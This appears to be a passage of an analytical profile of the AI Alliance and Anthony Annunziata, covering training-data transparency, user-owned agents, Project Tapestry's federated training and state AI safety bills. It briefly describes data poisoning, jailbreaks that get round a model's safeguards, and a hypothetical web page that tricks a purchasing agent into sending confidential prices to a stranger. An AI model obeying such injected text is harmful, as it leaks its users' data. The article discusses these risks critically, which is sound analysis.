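Access to the training data lets outsiders look for copyrighted books, personal details and languages that barely appear. They can also check whether the developer trained the model on questions from a public test, which would inflate its score. OSI adds that companies building on a model need such information to meet their own legal duties, including those under the AI Act.

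Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, is harder to spot. Common Corpus, a Pleias dataset in the Alliance's collection, has 521 million rows. A person reading one row a second nonstop would need more than 16 years to finish. Software can search much faster, but someone has to specify what it should look for, and a competent attacker would make the planted examples look ordinary.

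Jailbreaking would not be visible in the training data. A user jailbreaks a finished model by wording a request to get round its safeguards, which can work even if the data contains nothing suspicious. OSI, which campaigns for disclosure, describes the behaviour of large language models as "often unpredictable and inexplicable" and says that even their creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

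Training data can be a misleading guide to what a model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved most of the tasks in the company's hacking test, but an inspector who found no hacking manuals in its training data might have concluded that it couldn't hack.

The article also claims that when hospitals use an open model, "data can be unlearned" and patient records removed. But deleting a record from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. To do that, the developer must retrain the model or use unlearning techniques that may leave traces. Hartley's point about control is sounder, because a hospital that runs the model itself doesn't have to send patient records to a supplier.

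A more basic problem for the Alliance is that most open models don't come with their data. The AI Alliance's *Contribute to the Future of AI with Open, Trusted Data!* acknowledges that the models' developers at best describe sources and methods in general terms, partly because the data's provenance is so murky. So the argument from visible data supports trust in OLMo but not in Llama, which the Alliance also counts as open source.

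Open weights offer a better argument for trust, even when the data are secret, because a company that holds the weights can keep running exactly the version it tested. The Alliance says evaluation provides the evidence for trust. Anyone can evaluate a closed model through the developer's service, but the results go out of date when the developer changes the model.

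## 2025: agents that users own, sovereign AI and state AI laws

After the Zurich event, Annunziata turned from whether people can trust AI to who should own it. His October 2025 keynote at Fordham, "Scaling Intelligence Outward", was about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. No recording appears to be public, but Fordham Now, the university's news site, quoted several of his remarks.

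### Agents that their users own

Annunziata's abstract, which Fordham University published, starts with the success of open-weight models. He lists models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral and calls them "major pillars of the AI ecosystem". He acknowledges concerns about safety and trust, and thinks the community is addressing them "head on". As a next step, he wants to give people and organisations expert agents that they own and control, which he describes as "the opposite" of concentrating knowledge and capability in AI models.

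He thinks this will take several advances in open source. The abstract names them without explanation, but the reasons are fairly clear:

- **Data and data structures.** An agent needs an organisation's knowledge in a form it can search.
- **Domain-specific models.** He wants these to be "utility-scale", which presumably means good enough for routine work.
- **Evaluation.** Owners have to find out for themselves whether an agent does its job.
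- **Protocols.** People, agents and tools need common rules for exchanging messages. Otherwise someone could own an agent and still depend on one supplier for everything it connects to.

Finally, organisations have to fit agents into the work of both people and software.

The argument is weakest where it moves from open models to ownership. An organisation can own its data, its software and a copy of the weights, but somebody else usually trained the underlying model at great expense. SemiKong, the chip-industry model, started from Meta's Llama 3. If Meta stops publishing weights, SemiKong's users can keep the current model but won't get a better Llama to build on. Expertise has spread to more organisations, but most of the capability still comes from a few large developers.

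In the talk, Annunziata gave two examples: an assistant for chip manufacturing that understands the field's jargon and limitations, and a model for ships that looks up information in real time to help prevent collisions. He said that both "deeply rely on interacting with expert humans" and that hard problems would need "human and machine working hand in hand".

This is the closest he came to discussing agents that misbehave, and it covers only some of them. A ship's officer can ignore bad advice, but Annunziata also wants agents inside "software workflows", where there may be nobody to check each step. Suppose a malicious web page tricks a company's purchasing agent into sending confidential prices to a stranger. If a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier may spot the same attack on other customers and block it for everyone. A company that owns its agent can switch it off at once, but only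 after it notices the problem. The abstract doesn't mention monitoring, shutdown or liability.

Others connected with the Alliance did take up the problem. The AI Alliance's blog has a post on DoomArena, ServiceNow's framework for testing agents' security. The post warns that agents "introduce new attack surfaces". Fordham University's programme lists a talk by Andrew Hoh of LastMile AI on building safeguards into agents, and another by IBM's Dinesh Verma and Fordham's Mohamed Rahouti on a protocol for secure communication between agents.

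Doni Bloomfield, a Fordham law professor who gave the next keynote, warned in his abstract that scientists may soon be able to use pathogen data to train models that design novel viruses. Specialised data like that on Annunziata's list can make an expert agent dangerous as well as useful, so not all of it should be open.

When someone asked about AI's power consumption, Annunziata replied that smaller models for particular uses could be more efficient than models big enough to "answer any question imaginable". This is plausible, since a smaller model needs less computation for each answer, but Fordham Now reports no figures.

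A month before Fordham, he was also due to speak at The AI Conference in San Francisco (17–18 September 2025). The conference's website lists him as a speaker but gives no title for his talk.

### From Japan to Project Tapestry

Sovereign AI applies the argument about ownership to countries. Under this view, a government or national institution should be able to build, run and control AI without depending on a foreign supplier. The idea also suits IBM, which sells software for running models on a customer's own machines.

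The Alliance had taken up sovereign AI before the Fordham talk. On 26 June 2025 it launched AI Alliance Japan, a working group for sovereign AI and industrial uses such as manufacturing, semiconductors and shipping. The initial members included IBM, NEC, Panasonic and Mitsubishi Electric. One of its first projects was to support LLM-jp, an open-source national language model led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The AI Alliance's announcement (2025) quotes Christopher Nguyen, the head of Aitomatic, but not Annunziata. The AI Alliance's web page for the group has "TBD" in place of a leader's name for all nine initial members, so it is hard to tell how active the group became.

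Annunziata's Fordham title returned in early 2026 as the name of an Alliance event in New Delhi. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), that was where the idea for Project Tapestry began to take shape. The AI Alliance (2026) launched the project on 8 April. Its partners are to train a shared model together while keeping their data at home:

1. Each partner receives a copy of a shared base model.
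2. The partner trains this copy on its own data and computers.
3. It sends back the changes to the weights, but not the data.
4. The project reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and sends the new version to everyone.

Partners can also make their own versions, which they own and need not share.

Annunziata presented the project at IBM's New York offices in June 2026. He said that the world was using only "a very small fraction" of its resources, "especially data". In the AI Alliance's paraphrase, he also said that even open-weight models typically hide their pipelines and training data, so they aren't truly open. That standard is much stricter than the "minimum essentials" of his 2024 slides, and it is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's own working definition, under which a model can be open source without its data.

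In the AI Alliance's June announcement of the project, Annunziata argued that humanity's knowledge "does not live in any one organization" and that the most capable and trusted AI "can't either". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since single companies have built the most capable models so far by gathering other people's knowledge from the web. His case would be stronger if they were running out of this material, and the Alliance cites an estimate that developers could use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. Hospitals, factories and archives hold much more, but they need a reason to contribute. As with InstructLab, whatever one partner teaches the shared model becomes available to the others, including its competitors.

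The most serious technical difficulty is that training can expose private data even when the data stays with its owner. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a hospital that sends only weights might still reveal something about its patients. Engineers can limit how much any single record influences the weights, but this usually makes the model less accurate. Dean Wampler, who helps lead the project's architecture, acknowledged the privacy risk in New York, along with the problems of uneven hardware and merging the partners' changes.

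The first experiments, which finished on 1 September 2026, show how hard the merging is. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States exchanged weights without moving any training data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that when the sites merged half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. According to the Alliance, Annunziata had said at the Paris workshop in May that the main challenge was the design of the collaboration, not capacity. The experiments suggest that unequal capacity is a large part of the problem.

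Another result was that further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This matters for the promise of models that reflect a country's own values. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, but it has not made clear whether that progress went beyond survey answers.

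Tapestry also changes what "outward" means. At Fordham, Annunziata argued against concentrating knowledge in models and praised small ones. Tapestry's partners would combine the knowledge of many countries in one very large model, which would spread control more widely but still concentrate capability. The Alliance wants this model to outperform every other because it thinks people won't adopt sovereign models that are much weaker than the best ones. If so, the partners may wait a long time for a model people will adopt, since the Alliance plans a small first model for the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale attempt no earlier than summer 2027, provided it can find the computing power, data and money.

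### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

The Alliance has opposed AI safety bills in California and New York, mainly because it thinks they hold developers of general models responsible for what other people do with those models.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess the risk of serious harm and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The AI Alliance objected in May and later supported a veto, arguing that the bill would chill open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. In its anniversary post that December, it argued more generally that laws that put undue responsibility on model developers ignore the downstream work that determines "the actual risk".

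Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, told Fortune (2024) that it was a "light touch, basic safety bill". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee argued that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and that its risk assessments were much like those developers already claimed to carry out. It also said open-source users need not fear a built-in "kill switch", because the shutdown rule didn't apply to copies outside the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

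New York's RAISE Act required the largest developers to write and follow safety plans. ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* lists the harms the act was meant to prevent as death or injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. On 10 June 2025, two days before the legislature passed the act, the AI Alliance (2025) sent the leaders of both houses a letter opposing it. The Alliance's blog post about the letter is dated 18 November, but so is its post of the June announcement about Japan, so this is probably when the posts were uploaded.

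The Alliance argued in the letter that:

- Developers of open models can't foresee or prevent every misuse, because others control how people use them.
- The bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York, and start-ups would lose free models they depend on.
- Its safety plans would create paperwork without clear standards.
- The amount of computation that goes into training a model is a poor measure of risk, since smaller models keep getting better.

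The last point is good, and the complaint about the lack of clear standards is reasonable. A company that can't tell what it might be liable for may well decide not to publish its weights.

The argument about downstream use is weaker for the disasters that the bill was about. When a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, most of the risk comes from how the bank uses it. But a criminal who downloads a model to write cyberattacks doesn't need an application developer. The original developer can't recall that copy, so the best time to assess the danger is before release. Developers of open models can also do something about misuse. Moonshot later modestly reduced its model's hacking ability by removing material from the training data.

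The bill's sponsors compared its rules to ordinary product safety. In National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes asks whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. Other supporters, in a coalition letter co-signed by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), argued that lawmakers had failed to protect young people from social media and should act earlier this time. These arguments support having some rules, but they don't establish how the rules should treat a model that anyone can modify. When OpenAI had warned earlier that developers would leave California, Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the law would apply to anyone selling to Californians, wherever they were based (Fortune, 2024).

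Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Alex Bores, also proposed a bill to make developers disclose information about their training data. According to the Alliance, Annunziata later criticised open-weight developers for hiding this and other information. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reports that AIN, an industry lobby group, opposed the bill, partly on the grounds that it would restrict open-source development.

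The Alliance kept opposing the RAISE Act after the legislature voted. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the Alliance's late-2025 advertising campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. By then, Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a near-total rewrite that was friendlier to technology companies, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. She signed a version of the act that December.

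The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to block state regulation of AI, but The American Prospect reports that the New York law remains in place. The revenue threshold exempts most start-ups, though they could still lose access to open models if a large developer withheld its weights.

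These positions belong to the Alliance. It signed the California statement as "The AI Alliance" and the New York letter as "The AI Alliance Association", with no individual's name on either. Annunziata sits on the association's board, so he probably agrees, but no signature or quotation connects him to the arguments.
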